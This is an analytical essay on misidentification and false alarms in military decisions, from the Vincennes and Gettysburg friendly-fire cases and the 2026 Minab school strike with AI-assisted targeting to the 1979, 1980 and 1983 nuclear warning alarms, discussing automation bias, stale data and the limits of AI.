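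That last fault is an association error, but it works in the opposite direction from the one on *Vincennes*, where a reply from one aircraft became attached to another. On *Gettysburg*, a fighter could reply correctly and still look like an aircraft that had not replied. The sailors' interviews show that these faults kept recurring, but a recording of what the screens showed for these two fighters in the final minutes would be stronger evidence.

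The investigators found that the equipment's faults did not excuse the decision. The Brazilian site Ubiratã Online quotes them as finding that the decisions to shoot were wrong given "the totality of information available" to the captain. If the quotation is accurate, he had access to evidence that the aircraft were friendly. He had poor situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. The US Navy blames too little joint training with the rest of the carrier's group, a lack of cohesion in that group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

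### Expectation and the missing reply

*Gettysburg* had been fending off Houthi missiles and drones shortly before, and there was apparently some confusion about whether that attack had ended. Janes notes that the carrier group had been in the Red Sea for about a week and had just carried out its first strike on Houthi positions, so it was reasonable to expect missiles. How much a missing IFF reply should add to that expectation depends on how often replies from friendly aircraft fail to appear.

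The figures below are invented. They give the probability that an approaching track with no visible reply is a missile, assuming that missiles never reply.

| Share of approaching tracks that are missiles | If 1% of friendly replies fail to appear | If 20% fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 67% | 9% |
| 1 in 5 | 96% | 56% |

After a recent attack, a crew is right to consider an unidentified aircraft more likely to be hostile. The greater danger is that the crew treats unreliable identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment as if it were reliable. When IFF often fails to get a reply from friendly aircraft, a missing reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

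People can also count an expectation more than once without a network, as two officers sitting side by side did in conversation. Rogers's adviser admitted that several things had influenced his belief that the aircraft was an F-14, including an intelligence warning about the 4 July weekend, the recent arrival of F-14s at Bandar Abbas and the battle with the gunboats. Rogers then listed the warning, the F-14s' arrival and the report of an F-14 code among his separate reasons for firing, although the report had drawn part of its credibility from the other two.

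### What machine learning would have changed

None of these inquiries blamed a trained neural network, but a modern classifier would not necessarily have prevented the errors. One that weighed altitude, speed and IFF codes might well have shown the *Vincennes* crew that the track resembled an airliner, though an arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing could have helped in much the same way. A classifier on the Iranian launcher would have received the same rotated bearings as the operator. On *Gettysburg*, a classifier trained on years of reliable IFF data might have treated an aircraft that sent no reply as unlikely to be friendly.

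A classifier also cannot give a crew more time to check its answer. In most of these cases, somebody nearby had better information, but the crew had only a minute or a few minutes to find that person, ask the right question and believe the reply.

### The drone at Port Shuaiba

On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six US Army Reserve soldiers at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* draws on an unpublished, heavily redacted Army report of nearly 400 pages. The Army's investigators found that American and allied forces intercepted most of the Iranian strikes in the war's opening hours but did not detect this drone. The defenders therefore had no track to misidentify and no decision to make about firing, so more caution would not have helped the soldiers.

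The post lay about 65 miles from Iran. Iran's common Shahed attack drones fly at roughly 115 miles an hour, so one would have needed about half an hour even by the shortest route. The post's defenders therefore probably had more time than the crew of *Vincennes*, but they could not use it without detecting the attack.

No public source attributes the failure to AI, and the available account doesn't make clear whether every sensor missed the drone or one recorded a faint signal that software or a person discarded. More sensors would help in the first case. In the second, the defenders could lower the threshold at which a signal becomes a track, but crews who have only minutes to decide would then get more false alarms.

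People's choices before the attack also affected the outcome. The Army's investigators concluded that "[e]very effort was made" to prevent deaths and injuries. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who survived the strike, disputes this in a complaint to Congress, alleging that senior officers ignored warnings about the thin fortifications and that the post had no dedicated protection against drones. Soldiers there also told CBS News that before the war they had seen American intelligence placing the site on an Iranian target list. If they are right, the Army's most useful warning came from intelligence it already had before the war.

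## Target planning with old data and fast approval

On 28 February 2026, the day before the drone hit Port Shuaiba, American missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. As in Kuwait, American intelligence already held the most useful information. But the planners of this strike had more than minutes to identify the target, because the school stood on a fixed site that had been in American files for years. An analyst could have looked at it again on any day before the war.

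### Where AI enters the targeting cycle

Planners call this kind of strike deliberate targeting because staff choose the target in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that have only just appeared, such as a moving missile launcher. In both cases, the commander sets the aims and staff then work through the steps below. AI can help with every step.

| Step | What staff do | What AI can do |
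|---|---|---|
| Developing targets | Establish what a site is, what it does for the enemy and where its boundaries lie | Detect objects in images, link reports, propose and rank sites |
| Checking targets | Test the intelligence, then test the target against the law and the commander's aims | Summarise files, compare images, flag old or conflicting records |
| Matching weapons | Choose the weapon and aim point, and estimate civilian harm | Recommend a weapon and a unit to fire it |
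| Scheduling | Set times and routes, and assign crews and support | Assign missions and draft orders |
| Assessing results | Compare the site before and after, and decide whether to strike again | Detect damage in new images |

Vetting a target means checking whether the intelligence about it is accurate, while validation means checking whether a strike on it would be lawful and useful. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, describes vetting as optional under American doctrine. Validation is a poor substitute because it relies on what the target file says. A lawyer who reads in the file that a building belongs to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader, will conclude that it is a lawful target, even if the building's use has since changed.

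The legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target requires more than an honest reading of the file. The duty comes from Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified that treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the time and means available. A headquarters with satellites and months to prepare can do a great deal more than a Patriot crew with one minute.

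Lawyers disagree about how far back the duty reaches. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes an analysis by Joseph Orenstein, who argues that failing to keep verified, current intelligence on a fixed site is itself a violation of Article 57 when the attacker could observe the site freely. On that view, the violation can begin when someone fails to update a database entry. A commander's defenders could reply that legal responsibility depends on the information people had, and that an officer may rely on an official record unless she has reason to doubt it. Much of the Minab case depends on whether the officers had such a reason.

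American staff plan air missions in a 72-hour cycle, and software shortens some steps more than others. Suppose planners spend 30 hours matching targets to weapons and aircraft, 30 on crews, tankers and orders, and 12 on checking the targets. If software cuts each of the 30-hour tasks to five hours, the cycle takes 22 hours and the checkers still have 12. But checking now takes up more than half of the cycle, so a commander who wants to shorten it further has to cut the checking time. If she instead asks for three times as many targets in the same 22 hours, the checkers have a third as much time for each one.

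The shorter gap between checking a target and striking it would not have helped at Minab, because it cuts the delay by only days and the record of the site had been wrong for years.

### How the school stayed on the list

The main evidence about the planning comes from unnamed officials who spoke to American news organisations, so the account of each step is only as reliable as the outlet that reported it. The evidence for the site's physical history is more reliable because anyone can buy the satellite images. Straight Arrow News reports that the school building and the base formed a single compound in 2013, and that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation published in September, says the walls and entrances were completed in 2017. An image from 2018 showed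 brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019. The note went into one of the unlinked systems described earlier, so the main targeting database continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times but did not update the entry.

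The site kept changing. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes an image from 1 December 2025 showing people in front of the school. The school's walls and grounds had been repainted since September 2024, and the base next door had gained new walls, new gates and two probable guard positions. By then the record was out of date for both the base and the school, and an analyst updating either would have had to look at the wall between them.

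Officials told Bloomberg that the administration ordered the assault in the last days of February, and that the urgency left less time to finalise targets. Planners wanted to cripple Iran's forces before they could respond, so sites of the IRGC's navy, which can threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, ranked high on the list. Analysts had meanwhile been updating old records. Aydogan (2026), who summarises a CNN report for the Turkish agency Anadolu, writes that they dealt with mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed ones largely unverified. A fixed naval site could therefore rank high on the target list even though checking its record was a low priority.

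The coordinates came from officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that they had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). According to NDTV, the same newspaper reported in June that targeting officials had relied on seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures, because an image from 2019 should have shown the wall and the play markings. The images may have been older or less sharp than the report implies, or the people who examined them may not have recognised what the changes meant.

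According to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts marking records that needed fresh verification, but senior commanders set them aside. "It was obviously old info," one source said. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites two sources who said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Officials neither confirmed nor denied the account. If the account is right, the commanders had reason to doubt the record.

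It is still unclear whether anyone formally vetted the target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but the Los Angeles Times could not establish whether those reviews included the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), human reviewers commonly check each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, which gave them another opportunity to catch the error. If they had only the old file, they would have had little reason to object.

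American and Israeli strikes began across Iran at 9.45 in the morning, according to US officials, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later (Amnesty International, 2026). NDTV reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school's compound. A reconstruction published in July by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still described the number of munitions and the complete list of the dead as unknown.

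Counts of the dead differ by about 30. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counted 156, of whom 120 were children. Iranian state media reported 182, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers. The Iranian count isn't just Amnesty's with more names added, because Amnesty's implies 36 adults and the Iranian one includes only 14. Iran had shut down the internet and Amnesty could not speak directly to victims' families, which makes independent counting harder.

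### The pace of the campaign and the missing reviewers

The school was one of more than 1,000 targets that American forces reportedly struck in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, roughly a third of the opening day's rate. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but staff had prepared the opening targets beforehand, so the strike rate is weak evidence of how carefully they reviewed them. To judge that, an outsider would need to know the number of reviewers and the time between the first draft of the list and its approval.

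The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme had employed about 200 people to reduce civilian harm when planning attacks and to assess it afterwards. According to Straight Arrow News, which cites ProPublica, the administration eliminated about 90% of that work. Central Command cut its team from ten people to one, though it later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the cuts, complained of "stupid rules of engagement" shortly after the war began.

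Officials told Bloomberg that no civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike. Nothing required such a review. If Central Command had wanted its specialists to review all 1,000 opening targets in two working weeks (80 hours in total), the one remaining specialist would have had just under five minutes per target. The original ten, dividing the list among them, would have had 48 minutes per target. Five minutes is enough to read a target file, while 48 minutes would also leave time to open a recent satellite image and search for the site's name.

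That doesn't prove that the larger team would have saved the school. It might have spent its time on targets in Tehran, where more civilians lived nearby, or trusted the same database as everyone else. *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026), on the opinion site ScheerPost, says that the Pentagon's Inspector General reported on 13 May that the department had systematically failed to implement the programme. The cuts removed people whose job was to ask who was inside a building, and no public account shows that anyone else took over that work for Minab.

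The deadline was also a choice. Laurie Blank, a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that haste can lead to errors, but she distinguished targets that appear during combat from planned ones. "A rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing," she said, particularly when a government chooses when to start the operation. A crew that sees an aircraft approaching can't postpone its decision, but Central Command could have left the sites with old records off the first day's list and struck them after someone had checked them, though with some loss of surprise.

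### The inquiry

Reuters reported on 5 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces probably responsible. The Washington Post (2026) soon reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error in the target list. The Pentagon then gave the full investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted an initial report in April. Central Command has held the report since then.

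Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, gave Congress a partial defence in May, saying that the school was "located on an active IRGC cruise missile base" and that this made the case more complex than most. Iran's foreign ministry called the statements a fabrication. Al-Monitor (2026), which reported the exchange, notes that archived copies of the school's website place it beside an IRGC compound. A missile base next door could be a lawful target, but that would not make the school one, and planners would have had to weigh the danger to the school. Cooper's description also doesn't explain why the coordinates included the school building.

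American analysts normally assess a strike in stages. They first determine whether the weapon hit its target and what it damaged, and Cohen reports that staff finished these early stages within a week. In the final stage, analysts, usually at the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for a strike of this importance. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. The official has a point, since the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been examining its own record. But one of the sources said that both reviews could have gone ahead, and that the DIA's could have served as evidence in the independent investigation.

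The secrecy also limited what other commanders could learn from the investigation. Investigators interviewed the service members involved, but according to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned. Other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran from the same databases. Assessment is the step where an organisation can discover that a type of record is unreliable and warn everyone who uses it.

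Outside bodies have reached legal conclusions without waiting for the report. In Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the organisation's Sarah Yager said the preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war, not a blameless mistake, even if nobody meant to hit a school. A UN investigation found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. NDTV quotes its finding that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". That last judgement is a strong one to make without access to the Pentagon's files, but the reported alerts would support it by showing that warnings were ignored.

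Senators have tried to force the Pentagon to publish its findings on the Iran school strike. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* reports that more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings in July. A Senate committee voted to restrict Hegseth's travel funds until he releases them, according to Amnesty International USA. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to wait until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way, but other officials said it had been nearly complete for months. News coverage since the start of November shows no sign that the report has been released.

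### The dispute over AI's part

In March, former officers and people familiar with the campaign told Semafor's Albergotti that humans were to blame. By their account, analysts missed gradual changes in the satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. In September, more than two dozen current and former officials told Bloomberg that the causes included over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence, the compressed schedule and the cuts to civilian-protection staff. They said some people at Central Command had expected the AI in the Maven Smart System to spot old or inconsistent information about a target.

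These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Albergotti's sources explain how the record came to be wrong, while Bloomberg's also explain why nobody caught the error before the strike. NDTV opens by naming AI as the main culprit, which goes further than the causes it then lists. Albergotti also went too far in concluding that the early suspicion of AI "turned out to be wrong", since he wrote less than three weeks after the strike, before the investigator had submitted a report.

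The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no public evidence shows that software decided on its own to attack a school. Accounts of what the software did contribute are less consistent. The Decoder writes that the language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* says that it does not explicitly create targets but identifies points of interest for intelligence staff. Bloomberg gives the most specific account of Minab, reporting that the site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The error was therefore in the data before any AI processed it. The ranking may still have mattered, because a mislabelled building near the bottom of a list might have waited for weeks, and someone might have checked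 it in that time.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises. Because Maven presents its many sources together, an officer might well assume that it had compared them. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. The addition shows that software can at least attempt the checking people thought Maven was already doing, though it isn't an admission of fault.

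Automation bias can explain only some of the reported behaviour. Staff who assumed a record was sound because Maven showed no warning were making an omission error, as Skitka's students did when they waited for the aid to signal each event. Automation bias does not explain the behaviour of commanders who saw an alert about old data and approved the target anyway. They disregarded the alert, which if anything resembles algorithm aversion. According to the sources, these commanders simply did not want to spend time on verification.

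Both explanations may be true of different people. A commander who has decided to accept old records can pass on a list that looks approved, and a junior officer who receives it may assume that the system and her superiors have dealt with any problem. It would help to know whether a person working in Maven would have seen the alerts, but the public accounts leave this out. CNN's sources say the alerts were in the databases and the target-development platform. If the alerts carried over to Maven, the staff whom Bloomberg describes had a warning on their screens. If they didn't, connecting the databases to Maven removed a warning attached to the data, and the omission was partly a design fault. The system's logs should show whether the alerts carried over.

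Without AI, a large staff with paper maps and the same database would have found the same entry and might have bombed the same building, as the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade suggests. But that staff would probably not have prepared 1,000 targets for one day. Maven reportedly reduced hours of work to minutes, and commanders used at least part of the time saved to strike more sites. Lawfare argues more generally that bad data was the likely cause at Minab and that AI lets bad data cause harm faster and on a larger scale. On the present evidence, that is the most defensible account of AI's role, but it assumes that the planners would have prepared fewer targets without the software, and nobody has published an estimate of how many they would have managed.

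### Would more AI have found the school?

Albergotti writes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human analysts. An internet search could have found the school, as could a scan of Iranian business listings, where Reuters located it. Some targeting experts made a similar case to the Los Angeles Times, calling for software that compares each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and sends any anomaly to a person.

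The best argument for such a check is that it would be more selective than the alerts were. An alert based on a record's age marks every old record, and CNN's sources say that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Suppose 600 of 1,000 proposed targets carry the alert, and five of those 600 are now schools or clinics. If each target takes an hour to verify, a headquarters needs 75 analysts to check all 600 in an eight-hour day. A commander in a hurry may well refuse to assign them. Suppose a comparison with maps and listings instead finds four of the five civilian sites and wrongly flags 5% of the other 995 targets. Seven analysts could clear the resulting 54 or so flags in a day.

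The figures are invented, but they show why a commander might accept the comparison after dismissing the other check. The comparison still misses one of the five sites. If staff assume that any target without a flag is cleared, as some already did with Maven, that site is in more danger than it would be under a slower review of all 600 old records.

Information about the school also had to reach the target developers. An analyst had found the changes in 2019 without Maven, but the finding stayed in a tool that the developers did not use. A program that made the same discovery in 2026 would have needed a connection to the list that commanders were approving. According to Albergotti, software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel was already available, but reviewers normally requested it only after they had noticed something odd. Nobody has said whether anyone requested it for Minab.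 Running the comparison on every fixed target would have made it unnecessary for a reviewer to notice something first, and commercial images of the painted walls and the football pitch had been on sale for years.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, has defended such tools, but he did not blame their absence. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. A better program would have needed targeting specialists to read what it flagged and a commander willing to take the target off the list.

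## Strategic warning and the decision to use force

Strategic warning requires judging whether another government is about to attack, and even a complete picture of its forces may not show that. By contrast, an analyst checking the record on the Minab school only had to find out what a building was. In February 2022, anyone could buy satellite images of the Russian troops around Ukraine. American and British officials concluded that Russia would invade, while French military intelligence, which could see the same build-up, thought Russia would be deterred by how much it stood to lose. They disagreed about what Russia's leaders intended, which sharper images would not have shown.

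Warning staff also have almost no real attacks to learn from. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), records that American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about missile warnings in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four times they went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers. They had never called a missile attack conference, which brings in the president. A program that always answered "no attack" would have been right on all 3,850 occasions, but it would miss a real attack. Engineers can train a model on simulated attacks instead, but the model then learns what its designers expect an attack to look like.

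Leaders also receive the evidence in very condensed form. Staff at a satellite station see flashes of heat, officers at a command post see a missile count, and a president may hear one sentence over the telephone. People drop caveats at each step, as language models do when they summarise reports. "Two thousand missiles" sounds like a measurement, but the listener can't tell whether it came from a sensor or a fault.

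### Sensors that work on different principles

American missile warning starts with satellites that detect the infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor. Ground radars then search for the missile itself using reflected radio waves. Sunlight reflected from a cloud can register as rocket exhaust on an infrared sensor, but a radar would find no missile. Radars can also be wrong, as on 3 October 1979, when one at Mount Hebo, Oregon, misidentified an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. The rocket's motor was not burning, so there was no exhaust for a satellite to detect. Few natural events can cause false alarms in both kinds of sensor at once, so agreement between them is much stronger evidence of a launch than agreement between two satellites of the same design.

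Confirmation takes time, however. A land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States from the Soviet Union, and the radars would have picked it up several minutes after the satellites. A missile from a submarine near the coast would have arrived much sooner. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, once took a call about a supposed launch off Oregon, probably during the Mount Hebo alarm. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him as saying the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

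A second kind of sensor protects against the first sensor's mistakes, but not against faults in the computers and communications that handle reports from both. The two best-known American false alarms came from such faults at NORAD, the US-Canadian headquarters that assesses missile warnings.

### Test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) explains that data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the data ran for three minutes, and eight minutes after it first appeared, NORAD was confident that no attack was under way. The staff could not immediately recognise the data as false because it simulated the kind of mass attack for which they had prepared. Ten fighters took off, as did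 the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

The warning centre established that the alarm was false by contacting the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough for officers to be sceptical from the start.

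The alarm came from test software running on NORAD's computers, whose output reached the live display in a way that engineers never fully reproduced. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls that a distortion. NORAD's superiors had contributed to the failure by refusing, for lack of funds, its request for a separate test computer. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test centre for $16 million.

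The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may describe a different one. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report an attack by about 250 missiles, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places them on 3 June 1980. The later date fits better because the screens that night showed about 200 missiles and then about 2,000, and Odom wrote that he had monitored the conference call and found it "eerie".

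### A 46-cent component

The June 1980 alarm began in NORAD's communications equipment. To show that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent component failed and began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night from declassified records that do not always agree.

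| Time, 3 June | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, sees 2 submarine-launched missiles on its display, then 200 |
| 2.27 | Its duty controller sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2.28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2.31 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2.37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
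| 2.40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2.49 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2.51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2.58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

At one point the Pentagon's display also showed 220 missiles that had already landed. Hart and Goldwater list three clues that convinced officers the data was false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could check the first clue themselves because they received some of the sensor data directly, as well as NORAD's analysis. NORAD could not see what its own equipment was sending them. Engineers later gave NORAD a display of its outgoing messages and replaced the row of zeros with an ordinary line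 check.

The senators concluded that the system as a whole had worked, since people had recognised the error and the bombers were many steps away from a nuclear mission. But GAO, in testimony four years after its 1981 report, said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators were right that many steps remained, but people who already thought the data was false still took more than half an hour to end the alert, and the conference that the duty officer called to close the matter led to another aircraft taking off. On 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, the false numbers returned and the bomber crews started their engines again.

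The June 1980 false alarm ended safely, but the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officers might have been jumpier if the false data had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation. Reporters asked at the time whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and respond in kind. An unnamed US defence official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

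*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* considers what would have happened if a sophisticated AI program had produced the display. A call to NORAD might not have resolved the matter if nobody there knew how the program reached its assessment. The program could also have hidden two of the officers' three clues. Software that merged the displays into one picture would have removed the mismatch between command posts, and a language model asked to summarise that picture might have turned a senseless sequence of numbers into a plausible account of an attack. The officers could still have found the third clue, that the direct sensor feeds showed no sign of an attack, if they had checked those feeds.

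### Sunlight over Montana

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system that had entered service that year reported one American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where his job was to validate the system's warnings.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out the satellite's position and found that, when the alarm sounded, a line from it through the missile base at Malmstrom, Montana, would have continued to the sun. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But high clouds sit above most of the atmosphere, and near the equinox they could reflect sunlight straight into the sensor. They present this explanation as a guess, but it fits the geometry and the growing count of reported launches, since one cloud after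 another could have caught the light.

Petrov judged the alarm to be false because he distrusted the new satellites and reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The Soviet Union soon added a satellite over the Atlantic that could see the same missile fields from another direction. It also used an infrared sensor, but the sun could not blind it and the other satellites at the same moment, so it gave some of the protection that a different type of sensor would have given.

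It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts say he did. Forden and colleagues found it unclear what launch arrangements were in force that night. At least three levels of command stood between his bunker and a decision to launch, and Soviet plans at the time probably required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before anyone launched in reply. His judgement was still valuable, because a confirmed alarm would have reached those commanders when both sides were expecting the worst, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner.

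Stanislav Petrov's rule that a real attack would involve more than five missiles was a judgement about American intentions. It would have failed at NORAD in 1979, when the false warning showed an enormous attack. A test procedure and a refused budget request caused the 1979 alarm, and a broken component and a badly designed message caused the 1980 one. In 1983 a computer's rule for recognising launches failed in conditions its designers had not foreseen, which is also how image classifiers tend to fail.

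### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a warning system always sounds during an attack and also sounds by mistake in one hour out of 1,000, or about nine times a year. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,000. In quiet times, analysts might put the chance of an attack in a given hour at one in a million, or just under 1% a year. An alarm raises that hourly chance to about 0.1%. If a crisis has already raised the hourly chance to one in a thousand, the same alarm raises it to about 50%.

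A radar check can then change the estimated odds of a real attack again. The table is based on the assumptions that the radars would detect 99% of real attacks, that a radar report of missiles would multiply the odds by another 1,000, and that radar errors are independent of satellite errors.

| | Quiet times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| After the satellite alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
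| If the radars then find nothing | 0.001% | 1% |
| If the radars also report missiles | 50% | 99.9% |

Two independent alarms in quiet times, or just one in a crisis, leave an even chance that no attack is under way. This is why low tension helped in 1979, and why leaders have the most to gain from waiting for radar data in a crisis, though that is also when they will feel the most pressure not to wait.

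An error in the estimated chance of attack before the alarm carries through to the estimate after it. If the true chance before the alarm was one in 10,000 and frightened advisers put it at one in 1,000, they will think an attack is 50% likely when the right figure is 9%. The multiplier may also change. In a crisis, armies hold exercises, operators make their sensors more sensitive and opponents interfere with networks, so false alarms may become more common. Ten times as many false alarms would cut the multiplier from 1,000 to 100, which would lower the advisers' 50% to 9%.

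Nobody can measure the starting estimate of the chance of war the way an engineer measures a radar's error. A program that reads news reports and counts troop movements could calculate that chance to three decimal places, but there have been too few comparable crises to test whether such numbers are calibrated. The program could also lead people to count the same evidence twice, if the troop movements that raised its estimate had already persuaded officers to lower the alarm threshold.

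### RYAN and the search for signs of attack

In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence tried to detect preparations for war before anyone launched a missile. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, described its main objective as "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". The resulting programme, called RYAN after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, gave officers abroad lists of signs to look for. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, copied some of these instructions. The signs included lights burning late in government offices and campaigns to collect blood. Moscow also asked the London station to watch the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid.

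The KGB used a computer model in this work, according to a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in 2015. The model weighed some 40,000 items of military, economic and political data and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB reportedly considered a score of 60 safe, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The score measured relative strength, so a low score was a warning of attack only if the United States would attack once it was strong enough, and the programme was supposed to test that belief.

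The lists of signs were similarly flawed because they covered evidence of preparations for war but not evidence against them, much as a leading question to a language model retrieves only the passages that support its premise. By Gordievsky's account, officers in London doubted that an attack was coming but reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow therefore received reports that matched its fears.

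Invented figures show how far this could distort a computer's estimate. Suppose each of ten signs is three times as common before an attack as in ordinary weeks. A program that treats the signs as independent multiplies the odds of an attack by 3 ten times, or by about 59,000, which raises a one-in-a-million chance of attack to almost 6%. But a large military exercise can keep the lights on, increase radio traffic and move troops all at once. If such exercises produce all ten signs in one ordinary week out of 20, the ten together can multiply the odds by at most 20, so the chance of an attack is at most about one in 50,000.

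Documents show that Andropov set this aim, that KGB stations received the lists, and that some senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike. Historians dispute how strong the fear was in November 1983, when NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent attack. It is also unclear how much attention they paid to RYAN's reports, so the programme is better evidence of how a warning system can confirm a fear than of how close it came to causing a war.

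### AI in decisions to start a war

In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish two ways AI could enter decisions to use force. In the first, governments let automated systems act on their own. Defences might respond to a cyber attack, or underwater drones might encounter an opponent's drones and escalate before anyone intervenes. In the second, leaders still make the decision but rely on AI for predictions and recommendations. Erskine and Miller predict that existing systems will contribute directly to decisions about war, and call this "imminent and inevitable".

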